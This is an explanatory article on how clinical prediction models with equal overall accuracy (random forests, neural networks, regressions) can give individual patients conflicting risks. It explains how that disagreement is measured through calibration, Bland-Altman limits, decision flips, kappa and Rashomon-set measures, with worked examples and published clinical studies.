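# Disagreement between independently trained clinical models on the same patients

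## What it means for two clinical models to disagree about a patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will have a particular outcome later (a prognostic model). GPs in the United Kingdom, for instance, use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when they consider prescribing statins. According to Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, researchers publish thousands of these models every year, so a hospital that wants one for a common condition may find several that perform about equally well.

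Two models can perform equally well across a population and still give different predictions for the same patient. For example, one may put the patient's risk at 10% and the other at 20%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) formally defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of models with near-equal overall performance that give conflicting predictions for individuals. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose overall performance is within a stated tolerance of the best model or a reference model. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in 2001.

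### What the output means

A model takes a patient profile, the full set of values it receives for one patient, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, the CRASH calculator gives 0.59, or a 59% risk of death or severe disability by six months.

Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by saying that, if the model is right, about 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient will die within five years. The figure describes the group, so nobody can tell from it whether the patient will be one of the 30. The group also depends on which characteristics the modeller chose to include, which is one reason to doubt that a patient has a single true risk.

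### Discrimination, calibration and decision thresholds

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or C statistic. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends partly on the patients, since a very mixed group is easier to rank. *Prognostic Research in Traumatic Brain Injury* reports substantially higher discrimination in unselected cohorts than in randomised trials, which admit a narrower range of patients.

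Because the AUC uses only the ranking, halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged. Calibration fills that gap. It is the match between predicted risks and observed outcome rates in groups of patients, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the outcome. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall outcome rate.
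- Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too timid.
- Moderate calibration requires predicted and observed risk to match at every level of predicted risk.
- Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, a goal they regard as utopian.

Two models can rank patients about equally well and still disagree about whom to treat. Researchers tested two cardiovascular models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on two million UK patients. Their AUCs were similar, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

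That 20% is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which clinicians treat, test or flag a patient. The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of only 2% for suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lungs and kill, because a missed clot is much worse than an unnecessary scan. A decision flip occurs when replacing one model with another moves a patient across the threshold.

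*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging medical models mainly on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, where utility means whether the model leads to better decisions on average. All three summarise performance across many patients, and none compares two models' predictions for the same person.

### How three model families produce a probability

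Logistic regression multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability using an S-shaped curve. With characteristics x₁ to xₖ, weights b₁ to bₖ and constant b₀, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)). Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the outcomes in the training data most likely. Unless the modeller adds extra terms, a characteristic shifts the total by the same amount regardless of the patient's other characteristics, and risk rises or falls smoothly with age or blood pressure.

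A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often several hundred. For each tree, the software draws a random sample of the training patients and splits it repeatedly with simple rules (age above 60 or not), choosing each rule from a random subset of the characteristics, until the groups reach a minimum size. These final groups are called leaves, and a new patient lands in one leaf of every tree. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to turn these leaves into a probability in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*. The first counts votes, so if most training patients in 400 of 500 leaves had the outcome, the risk is 80%. The second averages the outcome rates in the leaves, as *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier* does in the widely used software library scikit-learn. If a patient lands in a leaf with a 40% outcome rate in every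 tree, the risk is 0% by votes and 40% by averaging. When Barreñada and colleagues mapped the predictions for women with ovarian tumours, the forest's risks peaked around training patients who had the outcome, while the regression's risks changed smoothly.

A neural network passes the profile through layers of units. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The output unit combines these results and typically applies the same S-shaped function as logistic regression. Without a hidden layer, such a network is equivalent to logistic regression. The hidden layer lets the effect of one characteristic depend on the others without the modeller having to specify these interactions. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error, so two runs on the same data can produce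 different weights and predictions.

### Identical inputs and independent training

Two models that give one patient different risks disagree only if they predict the same outcome from the same facts. Both must therefore receive the same variables, coded the same way, although either may give some of them no weight. Yusufujiang and colleagues recorded d-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, as a yes/no value, so a model given the measured concentration would have had more information. They also filled in missing values once and gave all five of their models the same completed records, so that differences in handling missing data could not be mistaken for differences between methods.

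The models must also predict the same outcome over the same time horizon. CRASH estimates the risk of death within 14 days and the risk of death or severe disability by six months, and a difference between those two estimates is not a disagreement. The timing of the inputs matters too. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that a model for use before surgery must rely on what doctors know before surgery. Comparing it with a model that includes measurements from the operating theatre would mean comparing predictions based on different information about the patient.

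Two models are trained independently when each is fitted and tuned separately and neither learns from the other's predictions. If both learn from the same patients, this independence is weak, because errors in the diagnoses, a missing risk factor and the habits of the hospitals that supplied the records affect both models. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained image-reading networks in batches of 50. The networks in each batch differed only in some of their random starting weights. They disagreed about some images, but on others many of them made the same wrong diagnosis.

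Training the models on different patients would make them more independent. But if one model learns from patients in Leuven and the other from patients in Rome, a conflict may reflect differences between the hospitals as much as differences between the methods.

### An example with 400 patients

In an invented example, a clinic records two yes/no features for each of 400 patients, with 100 patients in each combination. Models A and B both receive the two features, but A ends up using only feature 1 and B only feature 2.

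| Patient profile | Patients | Patients with the outcome | Observed rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Feature 1 only | 100 | 15 | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Feature 2 only | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Both features | 100 | 25 | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Of the 200 patients without feature 1, 5 + 15 = 20 (10%) have the outcome. Of the 200 with feature 1, 15 + 25 = 40 (20%) have it. Model A predicts these same risks, so it is perfectly calibrated at each level of predicted risk. Swapping the features in the calculation gives the same result for Model B.

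Their AUCs are also equal. The 60 patients with the outcome and the 340 without form 60 × 340 = 20,400 pairs. A ranks a pair correctly when the patient with the outcome is in its 20% group and the other is in its 10% group, which happens in 40 × 180 = 7,200 pairs. In another 40 × 160 + 20 × 180 = 10,000 pairs, both patients have the same predicted risk, and each of these pairs counts as half. A's AUC is therefore (7,200 + 5,000) / 20,400, or about 0.60, and B's is the same by symmetry.

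Yet the models disagree on 200 patients: the 100 with only feature 1 and the 100 with only feature 2. For each of these patients, one model predicts twice the risk that the other does.

Suppose the clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more. Under model A it treats the patients with feature 1, and under model B the patients with feature 2. Under either model, it treats the 100 patients with both features and leaves the 100 with neither untreated. The other 200 have only one feature, so whether they are treated depends on which model the clinic uses. Each model selects 200 patients for treatment, including 40 of the 60 who have the outcome, so these totals give the clinic no reason to prefer either model. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that medicine may have to accept that two models can have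 the same clinical utility while one recommends treatment for a patient and the other does not.

The threshold determines whether a difference in predicted risk changes a patient's care. Any threshold above 10% and up to 20% produces the same 200 decision flips. At 5% both models select everyone, and at 25% neither selects anyone, even though the predicted risks have not changed.

In this clinic, a model that used both features could predict 5%, 15%, 15% and 25%, with an AUC of about 0.65. At the 15% threshold it would differ from model A on 100 patients, whereas B differs from A on 200, so the amount of disagreement depends on which models are compared. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports the same dependence in hospital data, where 5.7% of patient subgroups showed a gap between a random forest and a logistic regression,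 but 42.4% showed one between at least one pair of five models.

Marx and colleagues give a similar example in which a further accuracy test would not settle the disagreement, at least for simple models. It has 100 cases and two yes/no features, and the outcome occurs only when exactly one feature is present. Four different linear classifiers (rules that add up weighted features and apply a cut-off) each get 25 cases wrong, and no linear classifier does better. Yet any two of the four disagree on 50 cases.

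### Disagreement, wrong predictions, miscalibration and instability

When two models disagree about a patient, they can both be wrong, as the 400 patients show. Among those with only feature 1, the outcome rate is 15%, so A's 20% is five points too high and B's 10% is five points too low. The models agree on patients with neither feature, where both are five points too high, and on patients with both features, where both are five points too low. Each model is therefore off by five points for every patient in the clinic, but comparing the two reveals an error only for the half on whom they disagree.

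One patient's outcome can't settle the disagreement either, because doctors observe only whether the event happened, not its probability. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% stays healthy, the prediction may still be correct, since most patients with that risk stay healthy.

Miscalibration can also produce disagreement, but this kind is easier to resolve. Suppose a model C doubles all of A's predictions, to 20% and 40%. It ranks patients exactly as A does and has the same AUC, but differs from A on all 400 patients. A calibration check shows that C is the miscalibrated model, because only 10% and 20% of the patients in its two groups have the outcome. Halving C's predictions removes the disagreement. A calibration check can't settle the disagreement between A and B, because both models pass it.

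Models A and B are not strongly calibrated, and a finer check would show that. Model A predicts an average risk of 15% both for patients with feature 2 and for patients without it, but 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have the outcome. This check is quick with two features, but twenty yes/no features give over a million possible profiles, most of which would contain no patients.

Instability is variation in one patient's prediction when the same method is refitted on new data or with a new random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, study it separately from differences between competing methods. In one simulation, they drew 1,000 training samples of 100 people each from the same population and fitted the same kind of regression to each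 sample. Predictions for one person, whose true risk in the simulation was about 50%, ranged from 14% to 85%.

A single unstable method could even produce both A and B. Suppose the clinic's software builds a decision tree with only one split. Features 1 and 2 are equally useful in these data, so the software has to break a tie. According to scikit-learn's documentation, tied splits can come out differently from run to run unless the user fixes the seed, so one seed would give model A and another model B. Anyone comparing a random forest with a neural network therefore needs to refit each several times first. If the forest's prediction for a patient varies between 10% and 20% across refits, then one forest predicting 10% and a network predicting 20% is weak evidence that the two families differ.

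## How to measure disagreement on the same patients

Suppose a hospital has a random forest and a neural network that predict the same outcome from the same records, and it wants to know how much their predictions differ for individual patients. It needs both models' predictions for the same group of patients, and several refits of each model as a baseline.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Freeze both models. That means fixing the trees and weights, the coding of the variables, the way of filling in missing values and the decision threshold. Before looking at any results, the clinicians should also write down how large a difference in risk would matter to them.
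2. Run both models on the same held-out patients, whose records played no part in fitting or tuning either one.
3. Check each model's calibration on these patients, above all near the threshold.
4. Plot the paired predictions, one point per patient, with the forest's risk on the horizontal axis and the network's on the vertical. Patients with identical predictions fall on the diagonal. Lines at the threshold on both axes cut the plot into four parts, and the patients in the top-left and bottom-right parts are the decision flips.
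5. Count the flips in each direction.
6. Refit each model with new random seeds, and repeat the comparison for pairs of forests and pairs of networks.

Using held-out patients matters most for the forest. If its leaves are small, it tends to give training patients risks close to their actual outcomes, so a gap between the forest and the network on those patients may shrink or change on new ones. Yusufujiang and colleagues fitted five models to 6,087 patients with a suspected clot and compared the predictions for those same patients, so their comparison doesn't show how large the gaps would be on other patients.

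Checking calibration comes before comparing the models because miscalibration alone can produce a gap, as it did for model C in the 400-patient clinic. In the clot data, the forest overestimated risk in parts of the range. The network's calibration curve looked good, but about 5% of the patients it put below 2% had a clot. An error of that size is easy to miss on a curve that covers predictions from 0% to 70%, but it falls at the 2% threshold, where doctors would decide whether to order a scan. If a model fails this check, the hospital can recalibrate it on a separate group of patients and compare again. The change in the gap shows how much of it came from miscalibration.

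The refits in step 6 provide a baseline for judging the gap between families. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) explained that a medical instrument whose readings vary for the same person cannot agree closely with any other instrument. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, twice with a large flow meter and twice with a small one. About 95% of repeat readings on the same person should differ by less than 43 litres per minute on the large meter and 56 on the small one. Differences between the two meters ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute. Part of this disagreement came from variation within each meter, but someone who saw only the between-meter range would attribute all of it to the difference between the meters.

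Refitting a model with only a new seed gives the smallest baseline, which is zero for a logistic regression with a standard solver. Refitting on resampled training patients adds the variation that comes from which patients were sampled. Miller and Blume (2026) used both kinds of refit in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, and Riley and Collins recommend plotting the refits' predictions. A hospital that resamples should fit both a forest and a network to each resample, so that the variation in the data is the same for both.

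### Correlation

Many studies summarise the paired predictions with Pearson's correlation. If fᵢ and gᵢ are the forest's and the network's risks for patient i, and f̄ and ḡ are their averages, then

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²]

The correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if that line is not the diagonal. Bland and Altman give the example of skinfold calipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat. The readings correlate perfectly with half the readings, but the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable because one is twice the other. Similarly, if one clinical model always predicts half the risk that another does, the correlation between their predictions is 1.

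Correlation also depends on which patients are included. For the two flow meters, it was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among the rest. Bland and Altman remark that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than overall. Similarly, the predictions of a random forest and a neural network will usually correlate more strongly across all hospital admissions than within intensive care, where the range of risk is narrower.

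The scatterplot caption in the clot study by Yusufujiang and colleagues still mistakenly describes a correlation close to 1 as strong agreement. A low correlation is more informative because it rules out one model being a rescaled copy of the other.

### Bland–Altman differences

Bland and Altman's alternative is to subtract. For each patient, dᵢ = gᵢ − fᵢ. The mean difference d̄ shows whether one model gives higher risks on the whole, and the standard deviation s shows how much the difference varies between patients. The 95% limits of agreement are

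d̄ ± 1.96s

and if the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of patients fall between them. The usual plot shows each difference against the average of the two predictions. Plotting it against the forest's risk alone would build in a relationship, because that risk is already part of the difference.

Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, applied the method to cardiovascular risk in English general practice. When they compared a neural network with QRISK3, 95% of the differences lay between −23.2 and +0.1 percentage points, so the network nearly always gave the lower risk. This is probably because the network counted patients who left their practice before the ten years were up as free of disease. Li and colleagues found that models that did this underestimated risk. Much of this disagreement is therefore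 a calibration problem, which could have been completely invisible in a correlation coefficient.

The limits of agreement assume that the mean and spread of the differences stay the same across the range of measurement, as *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, points out. Predicted risks rarely meet that assumption. Two predictions that average 1% can differ by at most 2 percentage points, while two that average 40% can differ by up to 80. A single pair of limits will therefore be too wide for low-risk patients and too narrow for high-risk ones.

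When the differences grow in proportion to the risk, Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms first, which turns the limits into ratios. In one of their examples, from heart ultrasound, one measurement was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases. This method doesn't work directly for a forest that counts votes, because such a forest can predict a risk of exactly 0, which has no logarithm. A simpler option is to find the range that contains the middle 95% of the observed differences, separately for patients with low, medium and high average risk.

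Whether the limits of agreement are acceptable is a clinical judgement. Bland and Altman thought a difference of 10 litres per minute between flow meters would not affect a patient's care but a difference of 100 would, and they advised deciding the largest acceptable difference in advance. For risk models, acceptability also depends on where the threshold lies, which the limits don't account for.

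### Decision flips and kappa

At a given threshold, each patient falls into one of four groups: flagged by both models (a patients), by only the forest (b), by only the network (c), or by neither (d). With n patients in all, the flip rate is (b + c) / n. This is the share of patients whose care would change if the hospital swapped one model for the other, and it is the easiest measure to explain to a clinician.

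Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement for chance. The observed agreement is pₒ = (a + d) / n. The agreement expected if the two models flagged patients independently, each at its own usual rate, is

p꜀ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

and kappa is (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each classification is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But 52 of those agreements were "yes" and only one was "no", so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was just 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements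 split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

For clinical models, this prevalence corresponds to the share of patients flagged, which changes with the threshold. The same two models can therefore have a respectable kappa at 10% and a poor one at 2%. In an extreme case from the clot data, ridge regression (logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights) and a support vector machine (a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups) each gave all 6,087 patients a risk above 2%. They never disagreed at that threshold, but their kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). Kappa between ridge regression and the network is 0, as it would be for any model that flagged only some patients, because ridge regression flagged everyone.

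Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each classification, as 2a / (2a + b + c) for flagged patients and 2d / (2d + b + c) for the rest. For the dogs' left eyes, agreement is 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no", which is more useful than the raw agreement of 88% or the kappa of 0.18. They also describe an adjusted kappa, 2pₒ − 1, that removes the effect of prevalence but contains no more information than the raw agreement, pₒ.

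The invented clinic with 400 patients shows how these measures compare. Models A and B each use one of the two features, and model C doubles A's predictions. The differences below are B minus A and C minus A.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Mean difference | 0 | +15 points |
| 95% limits of agreement | −13.9 to +13.9 points | +5.2 to +24.8 points |
| Flips at a 15% threshold | 200 | 200 |
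| Patients who gain treatment when the clinic replaces A | 100 | 200 |
| Patients who lose treatment when the clinic replaces A | 100 | 0 |
| Kappa at a 15% threshold | 0 | 0 |

The flip count and kappa are the same for both pairs, but recalibration can resolve only the disagreement between A and C. The direction of the flips can help distinguish the two cases, so step 5 includes it. The limits of agreement for A and B extend to 13.9 points, although no patient's predictions differ by more than 10, because the limits are calculated assuming normally distributed differences. The differences here are far from normally distributed, since they take only the values −10, 0 and +10.

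### Ambiguity and discrepancy

A forest and a network are only two of the many models that a hospital could have ended up with. Marx and colleagues define two measures for a whole Rashomon set, both relative to a reference model, normally the one that the hospital would use:

- Ambiguity is the share of patients for whom at least one model in the set gives a different classification from the reference model.
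- Discrepancy is the largest share of patients whose classification would change if a single model from the set replaced the reference model.

Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity and discrepancy for data on whether criminal defendants were rearrested. Among linear classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point above the best, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. So the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of people, but switching to any single alternative would change it for at most 17%.

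Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two yes/no classifiers conflict over a case, one of them must be wrong, so the number of conflicts can't exceed their combined errors. If the reference model has error rate R and the tolerance is ε, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. The four linear classifiers described earlier reach this limit, since each is wrong on 25 of 100 cases and any two conflict on 50. Their ambiguity is 100%. In the rearrest data, the limit was about 66%, far above the 17% that Marx and colleagues found, so it mainly shows that less accurate models can conflict more.

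Ambiguity is a worst-case measure that counts a patient the same way whether one model in a thousand or half of them conflict with the reference. A large set will usually contain at least one model that conflicts with the reference for almost any patient.

### The range of risks across near-optimal models

Two models can make the same classifications but predict different risks. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, built an example with two models that classify all 400 cases identically and perform almost equally well. For one of those cases, the reference model predicts a risk of 9.3% and the other model predicts 40%.

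A patient's viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set assigns to them. The range may include values that no model in the set produces. Ambiguity and discrepancy can also be adapted to risks by counting a conflict when a prediction differs from the reference by at least a chosen amount, δ.

To find the range, Watson-Daniels and colleagues take one patient and one target risk, say 40%, and fit the best logistic regression that gives this patient a risk of at least 40%. If the model's overall performance is still within the tolerance, 40% is viable for that patient. They repeat this for every patient at eleven target risks. With a tolerance of 1% and δ set at 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35.3% in a breast cancer dataset and 95.8% in a sleep apnoea dataset, while discrepancy was only 3.6% and 1.2%, respectively. For nearly every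 patient in the apnoea data, some near-optimal model would change the risk by 20 points or more, but any one of these models would do so for very few patients.

The choice of δ needs as much care as the decision threshold. With δ at 20 points, a change in predicted risk from 1% to 15% counts as agreement, though it would matter a great deal for a suspected clot. Each model is also compared only with the reference model, so if one predicts 15 points above the reference and another 15 points below, no conflict is recorded even though the two differ by 30 points.

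This search works because logistic regression has a single best fit that software can find under added constraints. An exact search is generally infeasible for forests and neural networks, but researchers can train many models and keep those that perform well enough. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting collection an empirical Rashomon set. A hospital could combine its refitted forests and networks into one such set.

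An empirical set of refitted models can show that conflicting models exist, but it gives only a lower bound on disagreement because it can miss other conflicting models. Marx and colleagues also built such a set on the rearrest data by fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties. It gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the exact search.

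### One patient across 100 refits

Miller and Blume propose two measures for a single patient that use the whole pool and not just its extremes. The empirical prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the patient's predicted risks, so it covers the middle 95% of the refitted models. The empirical decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If k of B models put the patient at or above it, the rate is

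2k(B − k) / [B(B − 1)]

In an invented example, a hospital refits its forest 100 times and uses a risk threshold of 10%. For one patient, the middle 95% of the predictions run from 6% to 13%, so the interval is 7 percentage points wide. Thirty of the forests predict a risk of 10% or more, and 70 predict a lower risk. The 100 forests form 4,950 pairs, and in 30 × 70 = 2,100 of those pairs the two predictions fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The flip rate is therefore 2,100 / 4,950, or about 0.42.

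A disagreement rate of 0.42 is close to the maximum. With 100 models the rate peaks at 0.505, when they split 50 to 50, so a reader who assumes the maximum is 1 will underestimate how unsettled this patient's classification is. The rate also differs from the probability that the hospital's current decision would change, which depends on the forest in use. If that forest puts the patient below the threshold, it conflicts with 30 of the other 99, and if it puts the patient above, it conflicts with 70.

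Now the hospital refits the network 100 times, and 80 of the networks put the same patient at or above 10%. The flip rate among networks is about 0.32. Pairing each forest with each network gives 10,000 pairs. Only the forest flags the patient in 30 × 20 = 600 of them, and only the network does in 70 × 80 = 5,600, so the rate between families is 0.62. The average rate within families is 0.37. The extra 0.25 between families reflects a real difference between forests and networks for this patient. If 30 of the networks had flagged the patient, as with the forests, the rate between families would have been 0.42, no higher than the rate among forests. A conflict between one forest and one network would then be no evidence of a difference between the two methods.

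The average of these rates over all patients is the expected share of patients whose predictions flip between two randomly chosen refits. A single pair of forests gives only a rough estimate, so training more than two of each is worthwhile if computing time allows.

### Cases where the measures part ways

A wide gap between two models' predictions may leave the decision unchanged. For one patient in the clot data, the forest predicted 3% and the network 37%. Both are above the 2% threshold, so the patient would have a scan either way. For patient 195, ridge regression predicted 2.8% and the network 1.2%. That gap is only 1.6 points, but it changes the decision because the threshold falls within it. The first patient would stand out in limits of agreement and interval widths, while patient 195 would show up in a count of flipped decisions.

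A high flip rate can also come from small differences in predicted risk. Suppose a forest gives 1,000 patients a risk of 9.9% and a network gives each of them 10.1%. With a threshold of 10%, the two models classify all 1,000 patients differently, even though no clinician would care about a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Recounting the flips at slightly higher and lower thresholds would reveal the problem, because the count would fall to zero at 9.5% and at 10.5%.

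The opposite failure is a model that is stable but can't distinguish between patients, so measures of stability are only useful alongside measures of performance. In the 400-patient clinic, 60 patients have the outcome, so a model could give everyone the average risk of 15%. Refitting it on the same records would always produce the same predictions, so the interval width and flip rate would both be zero. Its average prediction would also be exactly right, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it couldn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) make the related point in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree with each other and all be wrong.

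### How the tolerance changes every result

Ambiguity, discrepancy and viable ranges describe a Rashomon set, so they depend on which models it includes. Loosening the tolerance keeps every model already in the set and may add others, so for a fixed reference model these three measures can only grow or stay the same. Interval width and the pairwise flip rate can rise or fall, because the added models may cluster near the middle or on one side of the threshold.

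The measured disagreement for patient 195 depends heavily on the tolerance. To two decimal places, the AUCs in the clot study were 0.84 for the two logistic regressions and the network, 0.82 for the support vector machine and 0.81 for the forest. A tolerance of 0.01 includes only the regressions and the network, whose predictions for this patient range from 1.1% to 2.8%. A tolerance of 0.02 adds the support vector machine and raises the top of the range to 10%. A tolerance of 0.03 adds the forest and lowers the bottom to 0%. Under the two stricter tolerances, a conflict between the forest and the network wouldn't count as predictive multiplicity, because the forest isn't near-optimal.

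The choice of performance measure matters as much as the tolerance. If model A in the 400-patient clinic is the reference and other models may have an AUC at most 0.01 lower, model C qualifies because its AUC equals A's, while the model that gives everyone a 15% risk fails. The result reverses with a tolerance of 0.01 on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. A scores 0.125, C scores 0.150 and the average-risk model scores 0.1275, so C fails and the average-risk model qualifies even though it cannot distinguish between patients. Watson-Daniels and colleagues likewise found that their results varied considerably depending on whether they defined near-optimal models by loss, AUC or calibration error.

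One remedy is to require similar performance on several measures at once. The general definition in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) allows this because it sets a separate threshold for each performance measure. It also sets a threshold for how much two models' behaviour must differ to count as a conflict. In the clinic example, requiring both an AUC and a Brier score within 0.01 of model A's would exclude C and the average-risk model but keep B.

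There is no standard tolerance. Marx and colleagues suggest making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in actual use. This means basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in measured performance, which can be estimated from bootstrap samples. With few held-out patients, that uncertainty is large, so the set is large too. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), which compares forecasting models, instead includes every model whose error is at most 5% higher than the best model's. It uses a percentage because the lowest achievable error differs between datasets, so a fixed margin would be strict in one and lax in another. This rule needs care when the outcome is hard to predict. In the clinic, 5% of A's Brier score is about 0.006, which is still enough to include the average-risk model.

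Any single tolerance is open to argument, so it is safer to report results over a range of them. Apicella and colleagues did this with pools of 100 networks trained to recognise letters, digits and everyday images, using ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The number of models within a tolerance was a poor guide to how much they disagreed. Varying the initial weights often left fewer models within the tolerance than varying the order of the training data, but those models disagreed more.

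Apicella and colleagues also checked how many models such an analysis needs. The estimated share of models within the tolerance had a typical standard error of about 10 percentage points with a pool of 10 models and about 3 with a pool of 100. They selected the models and measured disagreement on the same test data. A hospital can avoid this overlap by selecting the models on one group of patients and measuring disagreement on another.

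## How much equally accurate models have disagreed in clinical studies

### Five models for death after a heart attack

Models of the same type can disagree about the same patients. Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues (2005), in *Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality*, compared five logistic regressions that predicted death soon after a heart attack. Three came from earlier work on other patients and two from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs. The researchers applied all five to 40,830 GUSTO-I patients, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. They sorted each model's predictions into risk categories and measured agreement between models with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts nearby categories as partial agreement. Kappa was below 0.6 for most pairs of models.

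The three older models overestimated risk on average, and adjusting the constant b₀ corrected this. Their AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.78, and refitting their weights to the GUSTO-I patients raised the AUCs only to 0.78–0.79. The two GUSTO-I models, which used more detailed information, reached about 0.82. Steyerberg and colleagues concluded that anyone applying such a model should worry mainly about which predictors it uses and whether its risks are right on average.

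The GUSTO-I models had an advantage because they were tested on patients whose data had been used to train them. A bigger limitation is that the five models used different predictors, so the low kappas don't show how much models disagree when they have the same information about each patient.

### Cardiovascular risk in 3.6 million patients

Li and colleagues compared 19 techniques on records from 391 general practices in England. The inputs were nearly identical, since all but the Framingham model used the 22 predictors in QRISK3. Twelve of the techniques were machine learning methods, including several versions of random forests and neural networks from different software packages. The others were six survival models, which predict the time until an event, and another logistic regression. They held back a quarter of the 3.66 million patients for testing, and every model had a C statistic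 of about 0.87.

The predictions for individual patients were much further apart. Among patients with a QRISK3 ten-year risk of 9.5–10.5%, predictions ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% with one random forest, from 2.4% to 7.2% with one neural network and from 2.2% to 5.8% with one logistic regression. The models' predictions were mostly similar for low-risk patients and differed most for those at highest risk. Li and colleagues report that 57.8% of the 223,815 patients above a treatment threshold of 7.5% with QRISK3 would fall below it with another model. Of the 691,664 at or below the threshold, 13.6% would move above it.

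Much of this gap comes from how the models handled censoring. A patient is censored when follow-up ends before the ten years are up and before the outcome has occurred, for example because the patient moves to another practice. Nobody knows whether such a patient went on to have a heart attack. Survival models such as QRISK3 count the patient as at risk only for the years on record. Ordinary classifiers require a yes-or-no outcome for every patient, and the machine learning models in this study treated censored patients as free of disease.

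Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly over time, and half of them leave their practice after five years. The 500 who stay have 50 events. The other 500 have 25 events before they leave and 25 afterwards that are not recorded. If the patients who left are counted as healthy, the training data contain 75 events in 1,000 patients, and the model estimates a risk of 7.5%.

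Excluding censored patients, as some studies have done, causes the opposite error. The 500 patients who stayed and the 25 who had an event before they could leave remain in the data, so the model is trained on 75 events in 525 patients and learns a risk of 14.3%.

Censoring was much heavier in the real data. Only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients were either followed for the full ten years or developed cardiovascular disease within that time.

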